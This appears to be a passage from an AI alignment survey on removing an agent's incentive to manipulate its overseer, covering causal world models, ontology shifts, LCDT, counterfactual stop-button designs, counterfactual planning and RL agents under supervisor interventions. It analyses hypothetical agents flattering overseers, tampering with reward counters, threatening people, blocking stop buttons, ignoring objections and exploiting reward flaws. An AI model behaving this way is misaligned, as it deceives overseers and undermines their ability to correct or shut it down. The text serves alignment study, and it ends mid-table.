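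Armstrong and Gorman argue that errors in the learned model will tend to favour manipulation. The mace match increases spending by changing the ranking, so everything else the match changes also becomes correlated with high spending. A model that relies on these correlations will assign part of the gain to those other changes.

Real data may contain a few exceptions, but these can be misleading too. Someone who loses to the mace without changing their ranking might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then use artists' behaviour to plan for all players. Similarly, some overseers may stay sober through flattering work only because they skim it. Suppose a quarter of the sober readers see through the flattery and give it 3, while the rest skim it and give a routine 8. The average is 6.75, higher than the 6 for solid work.

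The counterfactual is easier to learn when the data include people's responses from before the agent influenced them. A commenter on the post describes a system that suggests five posts in a row and loses the user as soon as they decline one. Users have a 50% chance of accepting each cat post. They have a 40% chance of accepting a first panda post, but reading it makes them accept every later panda post.

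Five panda posts earn an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts earn 0.97. If the system assumes that the user's opinion of pandas never changes, it expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cat posts. The system can learn the 40% from data because everyone sees their first panda post with their original opinions. An overseer who has worked with one agent for months can't provide more first impressions, but a team could bring in new readers.

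### A side effect, or something worse

One of the researchers behind the original diagram replied that the lack of an incentive never ruled out influence. The agent may still influence the player's ranking as a side effect, especially if the ranking and the utility are statistically dependent. The researchers had already renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this distinction clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the ranking.

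Armstrong's point matters for safety even though the researchers' theorem still holds. The path test correctly finds no incentive in the diagram, but the agent acts on the numbers from its world model. If the model attributes the extra spending to mace skills, the agent will look for the match that produces the most extra spending, which is likely to be the most manipulative one. The stability that Farquhar and colleagues require offers little protection when the agent chooses actions by a score that rises with manipulation.

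### How much credit goes to the wrong cause

The running example has the same ambiguity. As we saw with models A and B, the records do not let us separate the effect of flattering text from the effect of a charmed overseer.

Let w be the share of charm's 7 points that the model wrongly credits to the text. The model then predicts that a sober overseer would give flattering work a score of

$$3+7w.$$

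The model still predicts 10 for a charmed overseer, so it matches the records for every value of w. The agent flatters when 3 + 7w exceeds 6, which means when w is above 3/7, or about 43%.

Since accuracy doesn't determine w, the training method does. Consider a simple linear model:

$$\text{score}=6+\alpha\cdot\text{flattering}+\beta\cdot\text{charmed},$$

where each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The records require only that α + β = 4. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because the two variables always have the same value, α and β receive identical adjustments. If both start at zero, they both end at 2. The model then predicts that a sober overseer would give flattering work 8, so w is 5/7 and the agent flatters.

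The correct weights for flattering work are α = −3 and β = 7. To find them, the model would have to learn that flattering text lowers the score, even though every flattering item in the records scored higher than every solid one. A language model might do this because its training text includes a great deal about flattery and how people see through it. But its accuracy on the records would not show whether it had learned the correct weights.

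Even if the designers cut the right path, misplaced credit can make the agent flatter its overseer. As with leakage, a smaller misplaced share is enough when manipulation is worth more, so a more persuasive agent needs a more accurate division of credit.

Direct measurement avoids this problem because the team only has to distinguish a score of 3 from a score of 6, however much manipulation is worth. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 16 independent readings has a standard error of 0.5. The team still has to keep those readers sober without changing anything else that affects their scores, which is the practical difficulty described earlier.

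### Why natural exceptions are weak evidence

Using overseers who happened to stay sober would be easier, but it requires much more data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) explains why with the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients' blood pressure and outcomes. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has already improved. Two world models agree on everything seen in training but lead to different treatments for these patients.

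| | Success in training, both models | Success with the other drug, first model | Success with the other drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because hidden characteristics, such as a patient's fitness, may affect both blood pressure and the outcome. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally good may therefore respond differently from patients whose blood pressure was improved by a drug. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision without knowing which model the AI has learned. Whether the observer can do so depends heavily on how often the relevant condition occurred in training.

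To apply their bound to the running example, suppose scores range from 0 to 10 and a share s of flattering work happens to meet a sober overseer, who gives it 3 on average. Nobody knows what the other overseers would have given if sober. If they would all have given 10, flattering work would average 3s + 10(1 − s), or 10 − 7s, with sober overseers. This is below the 6 for solid work only if s exceeds 4/7. Without further assumptions, observers can therefore rule out flattery as the better choice only if more than about 57% of flattering work already meets a sober overseer.

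Random assignment removes this uncertainty because it makes the readers kept sober representative of the rest. A small experiment can therefore be more informative than a large archive.

### What capable agents must have learned

Two theorems give some support to the hope that a more capable agent will work out the right model by itself. Both show that an agent that performs well must have learned something about its environment.

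The first is the proof by Richens and Everitt mentioned earlier, from *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed, and the result has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

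They also prove an approximate version for agents with limited regret. Regret is the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best achievable. When regret is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it. Weak causal relationships may be missing from the model. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

For an overseer, the amount of regret allowed matters. In the earlier test, in which experimenters keep the overseer sober in some episodes, an agent that always flatters never falls more than 3 points below the 6 points that solid work earns. An agent could therefore meet a guarantee of at most 3 points of regret without having learned anything about sober overseers. If this choice is part of a task worth 300 points, such an agent could still score within 1% of the best possible.

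The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect utility by changing the environment. This assumption fails if the agent can charm its overseer. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proof.

A larger problem is that the theorem proves that a robust agent has a causal model, but not that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. If the data contain no cases of sober overseers reading flattering work, and the agent has no other source of knowledge about such cases, the theorem implies that the agent will not be robust to a change that keeps overseers sober.

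*General agents contain world models* instead considers agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that anyone with access to the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

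$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals and records which one it pursues. The choice shows which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and many such choices reveal the probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates improved as the agents mastered longer goals, although every agent failed completely at some goals.

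The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.11 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, it allows an error of 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about it. If only one overseer in a hundred stays level-headed after reading flattering work, a generally capable agent could assume that this never happens.

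The guarantee does not hold for myopic agents, which care only about the immediate outcome of an action. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. This matters for designs such as the Corrigibility Transformation, which makes the agent care only about its immediate reward. Such an agent may have an excellent world model, but good decisions would not prove that it does.

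Agents that plan ahead may still not know how variables at the same moment affect one another. Suppose the overseer's state and the score both appear immediately after the agent submits its work. The agent could predict both correctly without knowing whether charm raised the score or the text produced both the charm and the score, and w depends on which is true.

The original proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, but an overseer's state of mind is partly hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random. The estimates are less accurate for agents that choose at random, but such agents must still have learned a representation of their environment.

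Neither theorem guarantees that an agent's model is accurate about an overseer who exists only in a counterfactual. Both show that an agent must have certain knowledge to perform well, but an agent can perform well on real tasks without knowing what an uninfluenced overseer would think of flattering work. An incentive-removal objective does depend on that judgment, but nobody can tell whether the agent has performed well on that objective without already knowing what the judgment would be. The theorem about robust agents is also limited to the results of interventions, which, as the previous section explained, do not determine every counterfactual.

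Richens, Abel and colleagues note that the method of offering choices recovers the agent's own world model if the agent acts consistently with that model, so designers could use the method as a test. They could offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed score and the score that a sober overseer would give to flattering work, then vary the guaranteed score. If the agent switches between the two options when the guaranteed score is 8, it is predicting that the sober overseer would give 8, so its w is 5/7. The designers would still need a real reading to know that the correct prediction is 3.

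### Accurate predictions from the wrong model

Experiments confirm that a model can predict well without learning the mechanism that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

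They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them. An automated search for formulas that matched its predictions found a different incorrect law for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas did not include distance. When the search was repeated on a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, it found the correct law every time.

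Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation using a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently kept the distinctions it needed to predict moves and lost others. A model that predicts an overseer's scores could likewise lose the distinction between an overseer who has been charmed and one who is impressed by excellent work, because both give high scores.

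The result shows that near-perfect prediction is not evidence that a model has learned the right mechanism. It does not show that the largest language models have the same weakness, because these models were fairly small (the transformer for orbits had 109 million parameters) and were trained on one kind of data.

Another approach is to have a language model write the world model as a program, which designers can read and test. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) checked such programs against every state and action in several small environments. A single request produced an exactly correct program in 169 of 198 attempts across the four simplest environments. In two harder ones, only 5 of 50 and 5 of 46 attempts succeeded, although repeated refinement produced usable programs for both. In the puzzle game MineSweeper, none of 149 programs was exactly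 correct.

Even a correct program did not guarantee good decisions. In an environment with four rooms, 40 of 49 programs were exact, but agents that used them earned an average return of 0.049, compared with an optimum of 0.639. The agents were limited by the difficulty of inferring the hidden state and planning with a limited budget. An incentive-removal design could fail in the same way if the agent had a correct model of the overseer but misjudged the overseer's current state.

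### Whether language models reason correctly about counterfactuals

An agent with the right causal model still has to use it correctly. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short computer programs. Each question gave a language model a program, one of its inputs and the resulting output, but not the value of a hidden variable. The language model had to determine what the output would have been with a different input and the same hidden value. In an easier version, the question included the hidden value, so the language model only had to run the program with the new input.

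Accuracy was 25–40% lower when the value was hidden, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. On programs with "while" loops, o4-mini found the exact set of possible answers 74% of the time, compared with 47% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 4% for GPT-4o. With three hidden variables, o4-mini fell to 42%.

The models had the most difficulty inferring the hidden value from the original output. Some tried every possible value, some assumed an arbitrary one, and others got confused working through unnecessary cases. A model of an overseer would similarly have to infer from an actual score how generous or tired the person was that day before predicting how they would have scored something else.

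Training can improve this skill. Vashishtha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on programs containing only simple "if" conditions. Its accuracy on programs with three hidden variables rose from 18% to 36%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised accuracy only to 23%. Newer models are probably much better at these tasks. But every question included the complete program, so even a perfect result would not show that a model can learn the program from data.

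Open-ended questions about people and institutions are closer to the overseer's case. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six models 220 such questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 65 out of 100. Part of the score measured how many of the causal steps in an answer had support in its text. On this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 73 for science and technology but 57 for history and society, and the other five models had a similar gap.

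The most common fault in low-scoring answers was a missing or unsupported causal step, which affected 49–70% of them, depending on the model. Between 15% and 39% of low-scoring answers drifted from the question's premise. An agent that drifted this way while imagining an uninfluenced overseer could instead predict the reaction of the influenced overseer it actually knows.

These scores measure whether an explanation is coherent, not whether it is true, because the questions have no single correct answer. A coherent but wrong account of why a sober overseer would enjoy flattery could score well. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the explanations, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges.

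*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes double counterfactual consistency, a check that tests a model's causal reasoning without labelled answers. Rejecting answers that failed the check improved several model families' performance on reasoning tasks. The check can detect faulty reasoning, but consistency alone cannot determine w. A world model with w = 1 predicts that sober and charmed overseers would both give flattering work a 10, and these predictions are completely consistent. Only evidence from outside the model can show that a sober overseer would give the work a 3.

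## Keeping the design attached to the overseer as the agent's concepts change

Suppose a team has this evidence, and its agent correctly predicts that a sober overseer would give flattering work a 3. The design can still fail if the agent keeps learning and its world model comes to use different concepts for people. The variable that represented the overseer's state may then represent something else, or may no longer exist.

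*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early example of such an ontology shift. An agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent's predictions have improved, but its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model.

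"The overseer's state" is a much vaguer concept than "atom", so a better world model is even more likely to revise it. In the running example, the revision could take several forms:

- The new model splits the variable into how much the overseer likes the agent and how carelessly they read. Suppose liking accounts for 5 of the 7 points that charm adds to flattering work, and careless reading for the other 2. If the design holds only liking fixed, flattery scores 5 and solid work still wins with 6. If it holds only carelessness fixed, flattery scores 8 and the agent flatters.
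- The new model merges the overseer's state with their view of the work's quality. If the design holds this merged variable at the value that solid work produces, both kinds of work score 6 and the agent has no reason to prefer solid work. If the design lets it vary, flattery scores 10 again.
- The new model drops the variable and predicts scores directly from the text. It predicts 6 for solid work and 10 for flattery, and the design has nothing left to hold fixed.

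Dropping the variable would not make the model less accurate on past records, because flattering text and charmed overseers always occur together in them. Any training method that favours simpler models would therefore tend to drop it.

### Translating the old concept into the new model

The remedy that de Blanc proposes is to translate the goal. Let U₀ be the utility of each state in the old model. A map φ gives, for each state s of the new model, a probability distribution over the old states s′ that it might correspond to. The utility of the new state is then

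$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s').$$

An algorithm searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction that together let each model stand in for the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's result there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly. Both models should also predict similar observations.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of 10 runs, the algorithm matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old interior positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

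The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. It can't see an overseer's state of mind in the same way. The translation also depends only on the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. This prevents arbitrary choices, but the algorithm can't distinguish two variables that play the same role. If flattering text and charm always occur together, it could match "charmed" with "flattering text" and predict just as well. The method covers only models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc says it is too slow for large ones.

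The research group ARC treats a more general version of this problem as central to AI alignment. Its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, announced in December 2021, examines how to learn a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A team could try training a translator on cases where people already know the overseer's state. But two translators might do equally well on those cases: one that reports the overseer's state according to the agent's world model, and one that reports what a human observer would conclude. They give different answers when the agent has charmed the overseer in a way that no observer can detect, which is when the team most needs the right answer.

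It is also unclear how much such training could teach. *Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses a hypothetical method that correctly extends human concepts from a small set of factual answers. If extending them requires understanding human values, the information about those values must come from somewhere other than the answers. One reply is that it comes from assuming that each concept has a true boundary and extending the concept cautiously, step by step.

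That assumption is doubtful for an overseer's state. Suppose a new world model distinguishes liking the agent from trusting it because its earlier work was sound. The designers have to decide whether the objective should hold trust fixed, and they can't settle this using only the labels "sober" and "charmed". The decision is partly a value judgment about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

### When only the encoding changes

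A design can also fail when the concepts stay the same but the model stores them differently. Everitt and colleagues give an example for reward functions that read the agent's beliefs, the remedy mentioned earlier for agents that fool their own cameras. One model might store 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9).

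Suppose the reward is the first number. The same belief gives a reward of 0.9 before the update and 0.1 after it, so the agent now tries to bring about state 2. The world has not changed, and the new model may be just as accurate as the old one.

The prospect of such a reversal can give a TI-considering agent, which plans for changes in its later objective, a reason to interfere with its own training. It may try to preserve its predictive model, or it could let the model change and rewrite the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent has neither incentive, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

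When a team updates the world model and then finds the overseer variable again, they also change the reward function. The agent therefore has to be TI-ignoring about both changes. Being TI-ignoring about one doesn't imply being TI-ignoring about the other, since Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may plan for changes to its reward function while ignoring changes to its predictive model, or the reverse.

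### A button press or a signal

Designers could avoid having to translate the objective when the agent's concepts change by defining it in terms of the agent's inputs, whose format stays the same. De Blanc notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of a universal agent, works this way because it maximises the values on a reward channel. But the reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

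Koen Holtman and Alex Turner, two AI safety researchers, disagreed online about how much designers can achieve with signals alone. Holtman had proved in a 2019 paper that an agent with a certain safety layer would meet several conditions for corrigibility. Turner objected that nobody knows how to pick out things reliably in an agent's world model, so the paper should have stated that it assumed a recognisable "button pressed" event. Holtman answered that existing agents routinely pick out simple binary signals.

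Turner agreed about existing agents, but asked how an agent like AIXI that receives only a 0 or a 1 from the button could distinguish worlds where humans press the button from worlds where a rock falls on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had also doubted the claims in the paper's abstract.

Holtman replied that the design does not need to distinguish a press by a human from a press by a rock, because any press stops the agent. Holtman preferred an occasional accidental stop to relying on a learned classifier to make that distinction in every emergency. Without a massive breakthrough, Holtman advised against building agents that rebuild their whole reasoning system and may go through an ontological crisis.

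Holtman's answer works for a stop button because people want every press to take effect. It also works for designs that protect a stored reward function or, like Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation, a designated channel for updates. It does not work for a design that has to remove the effect of charm from an overseer's judgment. A rating of 10 for excellent work and a rating of 10 from a charmed overseer arrive through the same channel as the same number, so the design needs a variable for the overseer's state.

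Relying on signals also has a drawback, even where it works. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, suggests requiring a learned model to predict sensor readings correctly, even if people can interpret nothing else in it. A new model can meet this requirement whatever concepts it uses, but the agent then optimises the readings. If its reward depends on a paperclip counter, it can increase that reward by making paperclips, altering the counter, or altering the part of its own computer that receives the count.

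Holtman proposes capping the reward at a generous estimate of real production and placing intrusion sensors around the counter and the computer. Let B be the most the agent could earn under the cap, and let the penalty for a detected intrusion be 200B. A tampering plan with a 99% chance of escaping detection gains the agent at most B but carries an expected penalty of 2B, so it isn't worthwhile. Designers have no comparable sensor to detect when an agent wins an overseer's favor.

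### Removing influence from the agent's beliefs

A design can remove the causal path from the agent's actions to the overseer either in the agent's beliefs or in its objective. In the first case, the agent plans as though it could not affect the overseer. In the second, it predicts its influence accurately but gains nothing from it. The difference matters if the agent keeps learning, because new evidence can correct a false belief but can't show that an objective is false.

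*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an agent that assumes its choice cannot affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. The agent starts with a causal model that labels which variables are agents' decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to another decision. It then predicts each of those decisions using a fixed prior over its own actions, whatever action it is considering.

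Suppose the overseer's score counts as a decision and the prior gives flattery a 50% chance. The agent then expects a score of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 whether it does solid work or flatters, so it has no incentive to do either. The LCDT post acknowledges this drawback, noting that such an agent couldn't even ask a human to open a door. It therefore recommends LCDT mainly for agents that simulate other systems, such as a hierarchy of people answering questions. A path-specific objective removes fewer causal links, since it holds the overseer's mood fixed but still lets the score depend on the work.

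LCDT also depends on the labels. Its guarantees disappear if the world model represents a human as a mechanism in which no single part is an agent, which could happen after an ontology shift. If the new model describes the overseer in terms of attention, memory and fatigue, with no variable labelled as a decision, the agent cuts no causal links and expects 10 for flattery and 6 for solid work.

The post suggests that learned models may develop a concept of agency anyway. Designers could also train the agent labels on human judgments, which would probably err on the safe side because people tend to see agency in too many things. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman pointed out that a single variable in a learned model may cover people, vases and conveyor belts, so designers might have to separate out the people first. Holtman also thought that imperfect labels would still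 suppress some manipulation.

LCDT requires the agent to hold false beliefs about its influence only when it chooses an action, because only then does it cut the causal links from that action to people. Between decisions, the agent can maintain an accurate model of how it affects them. This makes LCDT less vulnerable to new evidence than a design that trains the agent in a world where people never respond to it.

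### A stop button and an agent that notices

A writer using the name tailcalled proposed a design of that second kind in 2021. Let V measure how well the agent does its ordinary task, and let B measure whether people press a stop button and the agent shuts down. The agent's utility is

$$U=V_f+B_s.$$

The first term is the value of V when an outside intervention ensures that people never try to stop the agent. The second is the value of B when an intervention ensures that they do. Training covers both cases, and the agent has no control over which one it is in. It therefore gains nothing by frightening people into pressing the button or charming them out of it. But it has a reason to keep the button working, because disconnecting it would reduce B_s.

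Nate Soares, whose 2015 paper with colleagues supplied the rule against manipulation quoted earlier, raised several objections. One was that the agent could behave alarmingly to find out which intervention was in force. If people stayed calm, it could conclude that they would never stop it and concentrate on V. tailcalled replied that people in training could start out calm and try to stop the agent later, so their initial calm would prove little. Soares thought the agent would still have an incentive to work out which case it was in, and that a similar strategy would succeed.

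Another objection was that, after training, a capable agent would notice that real people decide whether to stop it partly based on what it does. It would find no sign of either intervention, so the variable its utility depends on would seem not to exist. Soares argued that the guarantees from training would then no longer apply. The agent might prevent people from shutting it down while it waited for an intervention to appear.

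tailcalled answered that a neural network could learn an exception. It might understand that people generally react to what happens around them, but learn from the training data that their wish to stop the agent is different. Soares doubted that a highly capable agent would accept such an exception without looking for an explanation. Everything else it had observed would support ordinary cause and effect, so it would probably work out that something unusual had been controlling people in training. Soares was wary of any safety plan that depended on the agent never discovering a fact like this.

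In a follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled agreed that the objection was a serious problem for uses beyond a stop button. An agent with a stop button shuts down soon after people first object, so it sees little evidence that they are reacting to it. An agent that gets continuing feedback from people sees much more of this evidence.

The follow-up uses the example of an AI that plans food for a meetup. In each training episode, a random draw determines which food will earn the reward, and an intervention makes people say they want it. The AI learns to treat what they say as evidence of which food will earn the reward. In reality, people tend to object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. Once the AI works out that its suggestions cause the objections, it no longer has reason to treat them as evidence about its reward, so it has no reason to respect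 them.

More training of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose an objection follows a suggestion by chance one time in ten. Six such coincidences in a row would happen once in a million sequences, so an agent that starts ignoring objections after six coincidences would lose almost nothing in training. In deployment, though, people might object to six suggestions in the first week.

tailcalled considered judging the agent by its worst case instead of its average, but expected the worst cases to be too extreme to be useful. More realistic simulated people would react to the agent's behaviour, which would give it back some control over them. tailcalled found no solution that seemed likely to scale.

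An overseer who reviews an agent's work every week is more like the people at the meetup than like someone with a stop button. Soares's objection therefore seems strong enough to rule out this design for most overseers. The problem also gets worse as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent needs less evidence to notice that its overseer responds to it.

### Changing the plan instead of the beliefs

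Counterfactual planning, the design in Holtman's 2021 paper, uses two models. The agent learns a predictive model of the real world and makes it as accurate as it can. From the predictive model it builds a planning model, which the designers have deliberately altered. The agent finds the best action in the planning model and performs it in the real world.

In one of Holtman's examples, people can use an input terminal to replace the agent's reward function, which currently rewards paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal itself to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000. An ordinary planner would enter the new function, and it would fight people for the terminal even if it expected only a 1% chance of winning.

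Like the TI-ignoring agent, Holtman's planning model instead scores every future step with the reward function currently on the terminal, so the agent makes paperclips. Holtman's two models show that the agent doesn't have to believe anything false.

In the running example, the predictive model forecasts that flattery will charm the overseer and earn a 10. In the planning model, the overseer stays uncharmed and flattery earns a 3. The agent therefore chooses solid work, even though it knows what flattery would do.

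This answers Soares's objection about what the agent notices. The predictive model already includes the overseer's reactions, so observing them contradicts nothing the design depends on. The input terminal example also has no missing variable, because the agent can read the present signal. Holtman responds to the related worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to see its safety mechanisms as obstacles and remove them. The agent looks for high reward only within the planning model, which doesn't contain those mechanisms.

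Soares also warned that an agent could build a copy of itself that wasn't connected to the stop button. Counterfactual planning does not prevent this. Holtman notes that a second agent built to earn more reward in the planning model would probably lack the first agent's safety mechanisms, and that nobody has solved the general problem of stopping such agents.

The altered planning model can create new problems. Holtman describes earlier simulations in which the people in the planning model attacked the agent because their input terminal didn't work. This changed how the agent behaved in the real world. The agent can also indirectly regain an incentive to interfere with the stop button. For example, it may plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and predict that the threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button.

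The designers must also be able to find the right part of the predictive model to alter. This is easy for the signal from a terminal, but finding the part that represents an overseer's state of mind is the same translation problem as before, and the designers have to solve it again whenever the model's concepts change.

Finally, the agent has to be a planner with a separate model that designers can edit, and a single trained network may not have one. Holtman says that designers could in theory train an ordinary reinforcement learner to copy a counterfactual planner's choices, but that the training might take impractically long. Soares also argues that training can produce general skills that an agent then uses in ways the training never rewarded, which could happen with this learner too.

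### Testing the variable after an update

A team with access to both models can check whether the overseer variable still represents what it should by holding it at its supposed sober value and reading the predicted scores for solid and flattering work. With the running example's numbers, different faults produce different scores.

| What the variable now represents | Solid work | Flattering work | Agent's choice |
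|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's state, as before | 6 | 3 | Solid work |
| Only how much the overseer likes the agent | 6 | 5 | Solid work |
| Only how carelessly the overseer reads | 6 | 8 | Flattery |
| The overseer's whole opinion of the work | 6 | 6 | Either |
| The overseer's state, with sober and charmed reversed | 8 | 10 | Flattery |
| Something that doesn't affect the score | 6 | 10 | Flattery |

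The second row shows why the team should check the scores as well as the agent's choice. The agent still does solid work, but 2 of the 7 points from charm now reach the objective, a leakage rate of 29%. If the agent became persuasive enough to make charm worth 30 points, the same leakage rate would raise the score for flattery to 11.6.

The team should check these scores against real readings from uninfluenced overseers that were kept out of training, because an updated model might reproduce the readings it was trained on without having the right concept. The team also needs to collect new readings from time to time, since the overseer's standards may change.

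Another test adapts the two maps in de Blanc's method by having the team translate each old state into the new model and back. In the corridor example, the two ends came back unchanged, and the interior positions came back correctly about 85% of the time. If "charmed" often comes back as "sober", the new model has probably lost the distinction. This test can't replace the readings, because it would not detect a mix-up between charm and flattering text if the two always occur together.

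A team should find the overseer variable again, and repeat these tests, in at least four situations:

- after any training that changes the world model, and before the updated agent works with a real overseer;
- when the agent gets a new kind of input, such as video of the overseer, that could lead it to form finer concepts;
- when the overseer changes, for example from one manager to a panel with an AI assistant;
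- when the predicted scores on the test cases change but the real readings have not.

### What freezing the model costs

The team could avoid ontology shifts by freezing the agent's world model. The overseer variable would keep its meaning, but the model would not reflect later changes in the overseer's standards, such as those that follow a new privacy law.

In the exchange with Turner, Holtman suggested keeping the agent's surroundings similar to its test environment. For a paperclip factory, this means keeping the agent inside and radically new technology out. Turner doubted that anyone could do this for a very capable agent, or even test one safely. The approach also suits an overseer poorly, because an overseer's opinions are supposed to develop.

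The team could instead freeze only the part of the model that predicts the overseer's judgment and let the rest learn. But the frozen part would still need inputs in the old format, so the team would have to translate the new concepts into the old ones at every update. Freezing may be useful for short periods, such as while the team tests an updated model before deploying it. Over longer periods, the agent either keeps using outdated concepts or has to change them more when the freeze ends.

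### A fallback when the variable is lost

If the team can't find the overseer variable in the new model, it needs a design that works without that variable. It can use the fallback that Everitt and colleagues suggest for counterfactual reward functions, which makes the agent TI-ignoring about the process by which it learns its reward function. That process can include the procedure for finding the overseer variable.

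When the tests fail, the team switches to the current reward function, so the agent no longer needs to predict what an uninfluenced overseer would think. This fallback is less vulnerable to ontology shifts because the current reward function is a stored object that people can locate, whereas an uninfluenced judgment exists only as a prediction in the agent's world model.

The fallback can also fail if the current reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, because a reversed encoding of those beliefs would reverse the function's scores. The team should therefore save each reward function with the world model it was written for, or define the fallback in terms of signals and accept the risk of tampering.

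The current function may also reflect the agent's earlier influence. If it was learned from an overseer the agent had already charmed, and it scores flattery at 10, switching to it keeps rewarding flattery until someone corrects the function. A safer fallback is an older version that the team has checked against real readings.

An agent with no stake in the learning process won't resist the switch, but it also has no reason to warn the team that the switch is needed. Unless the designers give it a separate reason to report changes in its concepts, the team will find out about a lost variable only from its own tests.

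## Checking what training produced

The checks so far concern the designed objective. If the path test finds no instrumental control incentive, an optimal policy for that objective gains nothing by influencing the overseer. But training produces a network that scored well under a particular learning algorithm in the situations it encountered, and that network is rarely an optimal policy.

An incentive analysis can therefore be wrong about the trained agent in either direction. The diagram may contain an incentive that the algorithm cannot detect, so the agent never acts on it. Or the designers may cut the right path and still get an agent that flatters its overseer, because another part of training rewarded flattery or because the agent learned a different objective that earned the same scores.

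### Four algorithms under one supervisor

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions don't always take effect, for example because a supervisor steps in. Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Three of the four algorithms they compared use the same equation:

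$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[Q(s',a')],$$

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The algorithms differ in what they use for the next action, a′:

- Q-learning uses the best action available in s′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's policy would choose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, after any intervention.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't account for interventions, so both learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions at later steps but not at the current one. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tests variations of a whole policy and keeps those that get the most reward, so it adapts to interventions in any way that increases reward.

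In one test environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either setting. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the environment's rules, ignoring discounting.

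| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
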